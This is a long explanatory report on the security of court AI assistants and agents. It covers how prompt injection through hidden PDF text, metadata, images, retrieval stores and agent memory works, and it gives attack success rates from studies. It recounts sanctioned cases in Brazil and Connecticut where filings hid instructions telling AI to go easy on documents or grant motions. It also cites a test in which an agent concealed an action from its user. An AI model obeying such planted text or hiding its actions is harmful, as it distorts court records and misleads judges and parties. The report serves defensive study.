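# Security of AI agents in courts: unauthorized actions, failed permissions and leaked data

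## What is a court AI agent, and what can it reach?

A court AI agent is a program that carries out steps of a court's work by itself. It may sort a new filing, enter data in the case database or notify the parties. Agents are still less common in courts than AI tools that only read case files, search for law and draft text, leaving the rest to a judge or clerk. Courts in China, Brazil, the United States and elsewhere have adopted one kind or the other since 2023, often because they have more cases than their staff can handle.

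Both kinds raise security problems that older court software did not. They read documents written by people who want to win a case, and they often have access to records closed to the public. Some can now change the court's record. The harm a manipulated or mistaken program can do depends largely on what it can read and change.

### The parts and how they connect

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces new text in response to the text it receives. It has no information about a particular case until other software supplies the documents. Its context is all the text it has at a given moment, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, case documents, search results and the output of earlier steps. The model receives all of this as one stream, with no firm boundary between a judge's request and a sentence in a party's petition.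 This makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in material the model will read so that it follows them instead of the user's.

Case files and law libraries are usually too large to fit into the context. Many systems therefore search a store of documents and add only the matches to the context, which is called retrieval.

A model produces only text, so it cannot open a docket or send a letter by itself. Developers therefore give it a list of functions in other software, such as a search for every filing in a given case. The model writes a request to run one of these functions, which is known as a tool call. Ordinary code runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then produces another tool call or a final answer.

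An agent is a program built on a language model that plans steps and carries them out by using other software. Meng and Liu (2026), in *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, guidelines written for a joint group of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions, say an agent is autonomous because it can work out its strategy and steps as the task proceeds. They list serving documents on parties, data entry and simple queries as tasks agents can do in bulk. An assistant only reads, answers or drafts, and leaves every action to a person. In a webinar for courts, Ankita Upadhyay of Thomson Reuters drew the same distinction between generative AI, which gives an answer, and agentic AI, which takes an action (Butler, 2026, *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings*).

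In a court, an agent's tool calls usually go to the case-management system, the database of cases, filings, deadlines and orders. What the agent can reach there depends on which functions it is given and whose login those functions use. A court can keep the list of functions very short. The National Law Review describes a search layer that indexes existing documents without changing the official database. A model behind such a layer could mislead the person who reads its answer, but it could not alter a docket entry. If the court also gave the model a function that updates the status of a case, the model's misreading of a document could end up in the record.

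### One filing, from upload to signature

Suppose a lawyer uploads a petition as a PDF. Different courts use the steps that follow, but few would run all of them.

Software may read a petition and write to the court's systems before a person opens the case. *Improving document processing with automation*, by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), describes a program in Texas that checks whether electronic filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance. It combines AI with robotic process automation, meaning scripts that operate other programs much as a clerk would. Butler reports that the system in Palm Beach County, Florida, identifies the type of each document, classifies it, extracts data and routes it onward.

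The next step is text extraction, which turns the PDF into plain characters that a model can process. The extracted text can differ from what a lawyer sees on the page. *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, written by Sagin for the bar association of the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, explains that most systems extract the characters stored in the file and treat their color, size and position as secondary. White letters on a white page are therefore extracted like any others. Optical character recognition, which works from an image of the page, would miss them, but modern systems seldom rely on it alone when the file already contains text.

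Extraction can also create a second copy of the record. Brazil's National Council of Justice keeps a store called Codex, which held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents as plain text, according to the council's 2023 figures. Administrators who set permissions in the case-management system have to set them again for a store like this.

The extracted text then goes into a model's context, and the model summarizes it. Shenzhen's system lists the facts and disputed issues from the complaint, the defense and the evidence, and suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, as described in Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). At this point the software reads the file and writes only to the judge's working screen, so the official record doesn't change. But if the summary leaves out an argument, that may well determine what the judge reads closely.

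The Shenzhen system also retrieves statutes from a database while it drafts the reasoning of a judgment. The judge first reaches a preliminary decision, the model then drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises them.

A person's signature turns the draft into an act of the court, but it does not prove that the person read every line. In September 2026, a court in the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina published an order that still contained the instructions to the AI, according to O Tempo's *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* (2026).

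After the judge signs, software may send notices to the parties as well as write them. In Fulton County, Georgia, agents close certain cases, notify the parties and trigger action by the treasury team, according to *Vision and Control*, a case study by the vendor, Tyler Technologies. Software that can change the official record thus tends to be used in the clerk's office, at the start and end of the process, while in between it mostly drafts documents for the judge.

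### Tools for judges

The Shenzhen courts launched their system on June 28, 2024, first for civil and commercial cases and later for criminal and administrative ones. Yicai reports that it had supported more than 600,000 cases by June 2026. That figure shows how widely the system is used better than how much judges rely on it, since it does not separate cases where the judge glanced at a summary from cases where the model drafted the reasoning. Some judges who handle small-loan suits have little interest in the system, because their cases need little reasoning. Most of Yicai's detail comes from Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong. He has studied the project since its early stages and knows the system well, but he also co-wrote the guidelines, so he is not a detached observer.

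In 2026 the courts added an agent function. When a judge asks a question, the agent plans the task and answers from the case file. Meng and Liu describe an architecture, dated to the same year, in which several agents cooperate. Although the system now plans tasks, its output in these accounts is still an answer or a draft, as an assistant's would be. Neither account describes it altering docket entries or sending documents to parties. The Supreme People's Court has built the system's functions into a national case-handling platform, which is being tested in 23 courts before general release.

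Brazil's labor courts alone have 26 AI projects, 14 of them generative, according to a document from TRT14, one of the country's regional labor courts. The best known is Galileu, which the labor court of the 4th Region (TRT4) developed and the labor courts' national council then adopted nationwide. According to TRT4's training material, Galileu helps draft decisions using filings and structured case data. It is therefore an assistant that can change a draft, but a judge must adopt the draft before it takes effect.

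LexIA, which the state court of Mato Grosso launched in 2025, is also an assistant, but one of its two versions can access more data. LexIA Web resembles an in-house chatbot with the court's own case law added. LexIA PJe runs inside the electronic case system and automatically loads the case file into the model, Sagin writes. This saves time because nobody has to select the documents first, but it also means that an opponent's PDF can enter the model's context before anyone has looked at it.

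The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, has a generative AI tool called STJ Logos. The minutes of its technology commission, *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (STJ, 2026), record 32 training classes for judges' chambers in May and June. The commission also asked for proposals to automate tasks in the court's coordinating offices with Logos. Depending on what is proposed, the tool could move from drafting toward acting, but as of August 2026 the commission had only asked for proposals. Earlier minutes (STJ, 2025) describe a knowledge base for chambers with links to the court's other systems, so the material within the tool's reach was already growing.

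Other Brazilian courts require closer human supervision. At a labor court in the 9th Region, ELO runs a chain of assistants and requires active validation along the way, according to TRT9's *1ª Reunião ordinária do Subcomitê de Inteligência Artificial* (2026). The Amazonas state court is developing Arandu Gabinete, which will organize documents and propose drafts under mandatory human supervision, according to Gusmão's *Inteligência artificial vai acelerar processos no Tribunal de Justiça do AM* (2026).

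Two large California courts are testing another assistant, a tool from the company Learned Hand that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that Los Angeles has a contract of roughly $314,000, and that six judges and their research attorneys there use the tool for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings. In Riverside County, seven attorneys have access under a $10,000 agreement, and the court does not use the tool for tentative rulings. The outputs link to source material in the case file, according to Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026). The Los Angeles court told CalMatters that it tests the tool on motions judges have already decided, although the contract allows use in live cases and extends to criminal motions to suppress evidence.

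A product's name does not always show what it does. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 judges in Québec tried nine "AI agents" built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which were assistants by the definition used here. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) explains that each judge had to supply material by hand, that the agents did not draw documents from the judges' devices, and that each agent answered only within its own specialty, such as translation or the Civil Code.

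Several other court systems are at an earlier stage. India was piloting a research assistant for judges in July 2026, according to IANS's *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). The UK Government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* describes two plans for England and Wales. The government announced in June that it would develop AI legal assistants and test them in controlled environments before any use in the Crown Court, and judges planned to use a separate tool to find trial-ready cases and group similar hearings. The District of Columbia's courts have an internal chatbot for staff policies and want to explore AI for docketing and case management, according to the D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*.

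### Software that acts on filings

The clearest cases of court software that writes and sends come from American clerks' offices and predate the current interest in agents. Between April 2023 and April 2024, a software robot in Tarrant County, Texas, handled 18,358 of 93,593 filings in three county courts, making it the most productive of the office's 26 workers, according to eFileTexas (2024).

According to NCSC, the Texas software was about 60% correct when it first ran and almost 95% correct after clerks had reviewed its decisions and fed back corrections. NCSC calls the later figure better than human performance, but about one decision in twenty is still wrong, and staff review less and less of the output.

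Butler reports that Palm Beach County has used its system on up to 5 million documents and that it runs 20 hours a day. Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025) lists AI uses beyond filing, including the review of applications for indigency, a status that can exempt poor litigants from court fees.

Fulton County gives its software the most autonomy. The software accepts civil filings in two courts and had processed more than 83,000 documents by the time of Tyler Technologies' case study, 93% of them "lights-out", meaning without staff. That is about 77,000 documents if the rate held throughout. Tyler's *On the Docket* describes another office that automates more than 50,000 documents a month and has people review about half. The office also uses agents to close cases after a satisfaction of judgment, the document that records that a debtor has paid. In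 one run, the agents send confirmation letters, alert the treasury team and start the follow-up steps, all of which staff used to do by hand.

It is less certain whether Fulton's software is an agent in the strict sense. Tyler calls it one, but also describes a "rules-based model" that county staff configured to mirror statutes and office policy, and does not make clear whether a language model chooses any of the steps. Fixed rules limit the damage by restricting what the program can do, but it can still take the wrong permitted step if it misreads a document. Shenzhen's agent, by contrast, can plan freely but, as described, has little power to change anything. A system that could both plan freely and make changes would carry both sets of risks, and the requests for automation at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice could lead in that direction.

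### Why courts are unusual targets

Unlike a company, which can block a sender it distrusts, a court has to accept filings from both sides, including people with a strong motive to deceive it. The formal checks at intake test whether a document is in order, not whether its author is honest. Either side can therefore place text in front of the court's AI through the ordinary filing system, without breaking into anything.

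Courts also hold material that people were required to hand over. Sealed records, which the law or a judge has closed to the public, may contain a child's medical history or an informant's name, and they are often stored in the same database as public files. Upadhyay warned in the webinar that one mistake in an agent's permissions could silently and repeatedly expose privileged information across many matters. Butler's article cites no court where this had happened.

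Court documents can also have legal force, so mistakes in them can do more harm than mistakes in ordinary office work. A bad order can make someone lose their home or keep them in prison, and even a routine notice can start a deadline. A reviewer may catch a flawed draft, but an agent can send a document or update a record before anyone checks it, and a later correction may not undo what the recipient has already done.

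### What security has to protect

Security engineers usually divide their task into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to a record can read it. In the Québec pilot, the court could not guarantee that all processing would stay in Canada, so it told its judges not to enter personal information or anything confidential from ongoing cases. This rule protected the files, but it also prevented judges from using the tools for much of the work they might want help with.

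Integrity means that records and orders are accurate and that only authorized people change them. An attack on Fulton County's closing procedure could compromise integrity, though nobody has reported one. If someone filed a false satisfaction of judgment and the software accepted it, the court's record would show a debt as paid while the creditor was still waiting for the money, even if every later step ran as designed.

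Availability means that the system works when people need it. Officials wrote in emails that the US federal courts' electronic system lost "tons of cases" during an upgrade in August 2014, according to the National Law Review. Litigants can suffer from such failures. One court refused to accept a computer failure as an excuse for a late submission because it feared that missed deadlines would multiply. *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (O'Reilly, 2026) lists availability alongside data quality and security in the AI principles of the courts service for England and Wales.

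Agents make this last aim harder to separate from the other two. The natural response to a suspect agent is to switch it off. In Fulton County, clerks would then have to handle nearly 12,000 more documents a month, and the office has moved its staff to other work.

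## How can a filed document give orders to a court's AI?

A sentence in a filed document may be enough to steer a court's AI, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from the text it has to analyze.

### One stream of text

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. A case-management system stores a petition as data and does not carry out what the petition demands. Programmers sometimes fail to maintain this separation, which makes SQL injection possible: an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form, and the program runs them. A program that properly separates commands from data prevents this attack.

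A language model's context does not separate instructions from data, which Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) identify in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* as the root cause of prompt injection. Developers label the parts of the context, for instance with a marker where a document begins, but the labels are also text and an attacker can imitate them. Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino, discussing petitions in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026), a volume of Brazilian legal research, likewise argue that the line between control and data is only a convention. The imitation does not have to be exact. An ordinary program rejects a malformed marker, but a model estimates what the text probably means, and Choi and colleagues found that models often accepted the flawed copy.

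Developers also train models to rank the user's instructions above anything in a document. This makes a model less likely to follow a planted sentence, but does not guarantee that it never will.

The wording of an instruction doesn't always show whether it is legitimate. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives an example from a company's legal department. The general counsel has told an AI assistant that paralegals may ask it to log status updates, but that anything sent to outside lawyers needs the general counsel's approval. A paralegal then sends an email asking the assistant to log an update on a patent matter and to tell an outside lawyer that the company accepts a contract clause. The assistant should carry out the first request and refuse the second, but both are politely worded, and only the general counsel's earlier instructions distinguish them. Court filings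 are full of such requests. A petition may ask the court to disregard an exhibit or dismiss a claim, and a model has to report that request without acting on it.

### A petition with one white sentence

Suppose a landlord files a petition to evict a tenant for three months' unpaid rent. The landlord's ledger, attached as an exhibit, shows that the tenant paid for two of those months. The landlord has also added a sentence in white text between two paragraphs of the petition, telling any AI that processes the file to leave out the payments.

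The judge who opens the PDF sees an ordinary petition, with perhaps a slightly wide gap between the paragraphs.

Text extraction typically drops color, so a sentence hidden in white text comes out looking the same as the sentences around it. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that extraction can destroy the evidence that a person could not have seen the sentence. A filter that checks only the extracted text can then judge the sentence only by its content.

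The context now holds the developer's standing instructions, the judge's request for a summary, and the petition with the landlord's sentence in it. If the tool loads case files automatically, as LexIA PJe does, this can happen before anyone has opened the petition.

If the model ignores the sentence, its summary might report that the landlord claims three months' rent and that the ledger records payment for two. If the model follows it, the summary might report only that the landlord claims three months' rent and has attached a ledger. That version is fluent and contains no false statement, and the judge would have to read the ledger to find the omission. Brazil's National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça) warned the country's courts in its *Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) that a summary can look impartial and still be shaped by a hidden instruction.

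The landlord example is invented, but the method has appeared in a real case. In May 2026, a labor court in Parauapebas, Brazil, fined two lawyers over a petition containing white-on-white text addressed to AI systems.

### Why a picture of the page gives a different result

Some systems read an image of each page, using optical character recognition or a model that processes pictures. Like the judge, they miss white letters on white paper. Direct extraction takes the text stored in the file without using the image, so it picks up those letters. The PDF standard allows the stored text to differ from the page image, partly for good reasons such as making documents searchable and accessible to blind readers.

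*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) tested 25 kinds of PDF built so that the extracted text differs from the visible page. The PDFs were sent to seven commercial AI services in March 2026, with ten separate calls for each test. Every service took in planted text from some of them, ranging from 12 kinds for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. In 1,260 control runs with normal versions of the same documents, the planted text never appeared in an answer. The planted text consisted of false claims and wrong answers, not commands, so the results show that it reached the models and that they treated it as part of the document, but not how often a model would obey an order delivered the same way.

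A search for white or tiny letters would miss some of the 25 kinds because they contain no hidden text. In one, every letter on the page is visible, but the file maps the letters to different ones, so extraction software gets different text from what a person sees. In another, the software reads down the columns of a table that a person would read across, which can match an answer to the wrong question.

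The software that opens the PDF mattered more than the model. With GPT-5.4, 21 of the 25 kinds of attack got through OpenAI's interface and 17 got through Microsoft's cloud. Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 in documents of up to 80 pages, as would be expected of a system that reads pages as images. When Liu and Ming padded the document to 120 pages, 21 got through, and the user got no notice of the change. They suspect that the service switches to text extraction on long files to save money. A court that tested such a tool on short petitions could therefore get good results that would not hold for a full case file.

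### Other ways in

White letters are the best-known kind of hidden text, but text can also be too small to see, nearly the same color as the page, outside the visible area, or underneath another object.

A PDF also carries text that does not appear on the page, such as its title, keywords, comments and descriptions of images. Alcântara (2026), in *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais*, explains that some systems give a model these metadata before the document itself, as background. A slanted description there could bias how the model reads the document. Text can also sit in a layer that is switched off when the file opens, and many extractors read it anyway. Alcântara also cautions that document software can leave hidden text by accident, so its presence alone does not prove an attack, although a command addressed to an AI is hard to explain as an accident.

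An image filed with a court, such as an evidence photograph or a scanned letter, can also contain instructions. Character recognition may convert the words to text, or an image-reading model may read them directly. Thienpreecha and Subramanian note that checking a PDF's stored text misses words that exist only as pixels, while checking the page image misses text that exists only in the file.

Through retrieval, an attacker's document can reach the AI without the judge selecting it. The attacker places the document in the store that the system searches and waits for someone to ask a question that retrieves it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis about a store of building rules, sets out two conditions for success. The planted text must rank among the top search results for the question, and it must then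 lead the model to the attacker's answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) studies attackers limited to one planted document per question.

The thesis cites an experiment in which the attack became less successful as the document store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. A national collection such as Brazil's Codex, with billions of documents, may get some protection from its size. A search confined to one case file gets much less, since the file may hold only a few hundred documents and the opponent may have written many of them.

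A filing can mislead a court's AI without giving it instructions, by citing cases that don't exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identifies more than 1,000 court filings with citations that a language model had invented, and the number is growing. Most of the filers were probably careless rather than hostile, but the effect on a court's AI can be the same. An assistant that summarizes a brief without checking a law database may present an invented case as authority. If a judge then cites that case in an order, and the order enters the court's collection of decisions, later searches could return the case as something a real court had said. This last sequence is possible but not documented, and it would be hard to undo because the false case would then have a genuine source.

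### What an agent remembers

A model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software stores it. Some agents save notes and load them into the context of later tasks. If a sentence planted in a filed document gets into those notes, the model can read it again in tasks that don't involve the document.

Suppose an agent processes a petition with a hidden sentence claiming that the court has verified all exhibits from a certain law firm. The agent saves this as a note about how the court works. A month later, it loads the note while handling another case from the same firm. The note no longer looks like a party's claim, because it is stored among the agent's own records. Striking the petition from the docket would not delete the note.

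Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe a related failure in which an agent stores one user's private budget and later reveals it to someone else. They argue that a system should label data by origin and keep the label across sessions. Their position paper does not report how often attacks on memory succeed. Shared stores that courts already maintain, such as the knowledge base for judges' chambers at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, could have the same weakness if staff save AI-written summaries in them. Nobody has reported such contamination in the Brazilian knowledge base.

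### How a jailbreak differs

In a jailbreak, the person using the model tries to make it ignore its rules. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, identify this risk in police tools, where an officer might override the preset instructions or change what the tool redacts. The officer has a login, knows what they are attempting, and can see the result.

In a prompt injection attack, the AI tool's user is usually the victim. A litigant writes an instruction into a filed document, and the instruction takes effect when a judge or clerk runs the tool on it under an official login. Training staff not to misuse the system therefore does little to prevent the attack, and an access log would show only an authorized employee doing normal work.

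The two are technically similar, and both resemble legitimate use. A lawyer who tells her own AI which facts to stress also relies on its tendency to follow the text it is given. The CONPEDI paper distinguishes her use from an attack by its purpose, because she is directing her own tool rather than subverting someone else's.

### Changing an answer and changing an action

In the eviction example, the attack changes the model's summary, but the court's record stays the same until someone acts on that summary. If the same sentence reached an agent with access to the case-management system, the agent might mark a deadline as met or send a notice before anyone had read its report.

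An agent's report to its user may also conceal the action. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026) tested an assistant that a user had asked to check for urgent email. A planted message got the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user saw a normal list of messages. In a clerk's office, a similar attack could keep a motion out of the day's work without deleting it.

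An attacker doesn't always need a command to cause either kind of harm. Qu and colleagues point out that adding praise for a paper to its own text can sway an AI reviewer, even without an order to be generous. Legal briefs are meant to persuade, so it is harder in court to tell manipulation from advocacy. Qu and colleagues' test is whether the added text has any bearing on the right answer. If it has none, it should not change the model's judgment.

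False data can also redirect an agent's actions. Choi and colleagues put text in the body of an email that made it look like two messages, the second from a trusted sender. The agent still did what its user had asked, but it attributed the second message to the trusted sender. A court agent that accepted a forged note of a clerk's approval would make the same mistake. Across six models, such forgeries worked in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests on JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. Some defenses cut the success rate of planted commands to between 0% and 0.7%, but forgeries still succeeded against them up to half the time.

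### How often attacks succeed

Published success rates run from zero to 100%, mostly because the studies give attackers different powers and test different models.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) is the closest match to court drafting. It tested five models in 3,000 trials with planted text, having them turn one industrial document into another, such as a supplier's safety sheet into a hazard summary. The attacks worked 65.1% of the time. The rate was 57.0% when the text was in the source document, where a litigant would put it, and 73.2% when it was at the end of the user's own prompt.

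The choice of model made the biggest difference. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was manipulated in 89.7% of trials, GPT-4o in 55.8% and a Claude Sonnet model in 10.7%. A court that runs a small open model on its own servers to keep case files private may therefore make its AI easier to manipulate.

The type of planted text also mattered. Telling a model to ignore its instructions worked 47.7% of the time. Telling it that a fact in the document was wrong and supplying another worked far better. This succeeded in every trial with GPT-4o and in 45% with Claude Sonnet. Watson and colleagues suggest this is because a correction looks like something a real user might ask for. This is a problem for courts, where parties routinely dispute facts. However, the study used synthetic documents and counted an attack as successful whenever the planted marker appeared in the output.

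An attack can still work when it is hidden in a long document. *LongPIBench* (2026), a test of injection in long inputs, reports that one small open model summarizing email did what the attacker wanted in 34% to 79% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 2% without an attack.

Attacks succeed much less often against stronger models acting as agents. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action without mentioning it in its final answer. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Attacks worked against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers treat these results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because contestants could see the conversation, knew exactly which action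 to trigger and could try again as often as they liked.

The success rate of attacks on a single model can vary with the number of attempts and the agent's working environment. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding task, none of 200 attempts worked. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Court agents that operate old software through its screens, as a clerk would, resemble this setting more than the coding task.

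The best models have kept improving. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest. This is good evidence of progress on that benchmark, but little evidence of how secure a court would be with another model or an older one.

### Models that judge or grade

Researchers have also attacked models that score essays, review papers or choose the better of two answers. This matters for courts because a judge may ask an assistant which side's evidence is stronger. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) reviews 45 studies of such models and reports that attacks succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model.

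A litigant cannot watch the court's tool respond and adjust the text, but may be able to rehearse on a different model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) ran 200 trials per model across four grading tasks and found that attacks developed on one open model worked on another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. Attacks through the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, were considerably more effective than attacks through the material to be graded, which is normally the only route open to a party to a case.

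The wording of the user's question can weaken an attack. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a success rate of 98.6% for instructions hidden in scientific papers, but in the paper's own test they had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tries 15 attack methods and examines how the prompt template and the choice of model affect a judging model's robustness. A judge who asks for the weaknesses in each side's case may therefore get an answer less affected by hidden instructions than a judge who asks for a neutral summary, though nobody has tested this with court files.

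### What researchers have tested on legal documents

Few tests have used legal documents. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) planted instructions in contracts from two collections, one of 683 commercial agreements and one of 510 public ones. The researchers knew of no earlier security evaluation of how contract-analysis systems take in documents. Some of the planted passages were instructions on what the AI reviewer should report, and in others the writer falsely claimed authority over the review. The researchers measured whether detection software noticed the passages but did not measure whether a model obeyed them.

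Contracts also differ from court files because a contract usually comes from one counterparty and follows a familiar form, while a court file mixes pleadings, scans and evidence from people who contradict each other. The 29,322 PDFs in *CrackedPDFs* are closer to court files in format, but they are computer-generated single pages such as invoices and memos, and that study, too, measured detection.

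None of these studies measured how often an instruction in a petition changes the output of a tool that a court uses. The 57.0% from industrial documents and the 0.5% from the agent contest come from different tasks and different attackers, so the rate for courts need not fall between them. To measure its own rate, a court would have to insert instructions into copies of closed case files, run both the altered and the original files through its own extraction software and model, and compare the outputs.

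## Who has tried to manipulate court AI, and how were they caught?

Since at least May 2026, courts have been punishing people for hiding instructions to AI in their filings. Almost all known cases come from Brazil, and lawyers were responsible for most. The methods were simple, usually white or very small letters, and nobody has shown that the hidden text changed a ruling.

### Parauapebas, May 2026

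In Parauapebas, a city in the Amazonian state of Pará, a worker who said he had been employed off the books for three years sued for R$842,500.87. His employer never responded, and on May 12 the judge granted part of the claim. The judge also fined the worker's two lawyers 10% of the amount claimed, about R$84,250 or $16,000, because their petition contained white text on a white background, and reported them to the state bar and the labor court's internal oversight office. Published accounts mention no appeal.

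The hidden sentence was an instruction for "artificial intelligence" to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command it received. The sentence was in capitals and had a typo in its first word.

Accounts conflict on who found the hidden text. TRT4, the labor court that built the drafting assistant Galileu, says the software detected the text, alerted the user and excluded the text from processing. The judge then examined the passage himself before deciding what to do. The court's statement is reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), and Zeller gives the same sequence in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*. Lerer, in *When Text Became a Weapon*, writes that a court clerk revealed the sentence by changing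 the font color. Sagin says the court found irregularities in the petition by reading it, and adds that Brazilian court systems generally have no automatic filter for hidden text.

Some of these versions are compatible. Changing the font color is an obvious way to check an alert, so Galileu may have flagged the passage before a person made it visible. Galileu reportedly caught another hidden command in Bahia two months later, which makes TRT4's account more believable. However, the claim that Galileu also blocked the text comes from the court that developed the tool, and that court had an interest in publicizing a success.

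It is also uncertain whose AI the lawyers had in mind. In Brazilian procedure, the defendant, not the judge, contests a petition by filing a formal response and may challenge the documents attached to it. The sentence would have been most useful if the employer's lawyer had given the petition to a chatbot and asked for a draft defense.

The judge read the sentence more broadly. He found, in a passage that Zeller translates, that the lawyers wanted any AI used "by the opposing party or by the court itself" to produce a superficial response or a biased draft judgment. This finding fits the wording well for the opposing party but is harder to support for the court, because a tool that drafts judgments has no defense to write. The lawyers could still have meant to target the court's AI, since the sentence addresses AI in general, and a model told not to challenge the documents might overlook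 flaws in them when summarizing the file for a judge. But the wording is better evidence of an attack on the opponent's AI, although Zeller and Lerer both present the case as an attack on the court's.

### Paraíba and Bahia, June and July

By June 9, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) had reported cases in São Paulo and Paraíba as well as in Pará, where Parauapebas is.

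Later that month, a judge in Sousa, a town in Paraíba, fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 for hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). An appeal judge refused to suspend the decision while the lawyer contested it, PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports, but that refusal does not settle whether the fines were lawful.

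The bar can suspend lawyers, which is a heavier penalty than a fine. On July 30, the full council of Paraíba's bar upheld its president's decision to suspend two lawyers from practice while it investigated their use of hidden commands, according to PB Agora's *Mantida suspensão de advogados que usaram prompt oculto de IA na PB* (2026).

A labor court in Bahia fined a lawyer in July after Galileu, a court AI system, detected a hidden prompt. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), which describes the case, is an AI-generated summary, so its details call for more caution than those in a court document.

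### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, August 2026

The first known American case involved Matthew Elliott, who was suing New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer in the Connecticut Superior Court over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. He hid instructions for AI in a motion titled "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default", according to CyberPeace's *When the Filing Talks to the Machine*. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes the text as white letters in 3-point type.

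The instructions, which Alston Privacy quotes, told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and to seek to remedy the chief clerk's denial of an earlier motion by having that motion granted. The target is clearer here than in Parauapebas, because only the court could reverse the clerk's decision.

Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. found the text without any reported help from detection software. He noticed unusual white space while reading the docket on paper, according to Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. This is consistent with his decision, quoted by Berman in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, in which he wrote that the court had identified the text while reviewing Elliott's recent filings.

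Elliott continued after the judge warned him about concealed text. He hid more white letters in another filing, and on the morning of the hearing he filed a document with a concealed greeting and a hidden link to a YouTube video. He told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI as a dutiful citizen, because one-word "DENIED" orders made him doubt that anyone was reading his motions. He said the later messages were a joke, but Spader did not find this credible.

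Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, so no court AI read the hidden instructions and they had no effect on any ruling. He does use AI for other work. For this decision, he had Google's Gemini translate a Brazilian ruling on prompt injection, which he cited in support of his own.

Connecticut already had a court rule requiring people to verify what an AI tool produces, but the rule does not cover manipulating what goes into it. Spader therefore relied on the duty to be candid with the court and on a judge's inherent authority to protect the proceedings. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer.

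Spader added that Elliott could have addressed the court's AI in visible words, and he treated the choice to hide them as evidence of bad intent. This makes sense as a rule of fairness, because an opponent can object to a visible sentence. It protects the software less, since a model may follow a visible instruction just as readily as a hidden one.

Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically and required him to file on paper, which he called the narrowest measure that would reliably address the conduct. He imposed no fine. Elliott could still pursue his case and use AI to prepare filings, as long as he checked the results. The paper requirement is also a technical safeguard, because white letters disappear when a document is printed and scanned. Published accounts mention no appeal.

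### Two cases at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court

In September, Brazil's highest constitutional court detected its first case of attempted AI manipulation. A state appeals panel had annulled the appointment of a public servant who received her post through a racial quota. Her lawyer, from Minas Gerais, hid the same passage twice in one of his filings. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that the passage ran to more than 400 words and had a title promising strong arguments for granting the appeal.

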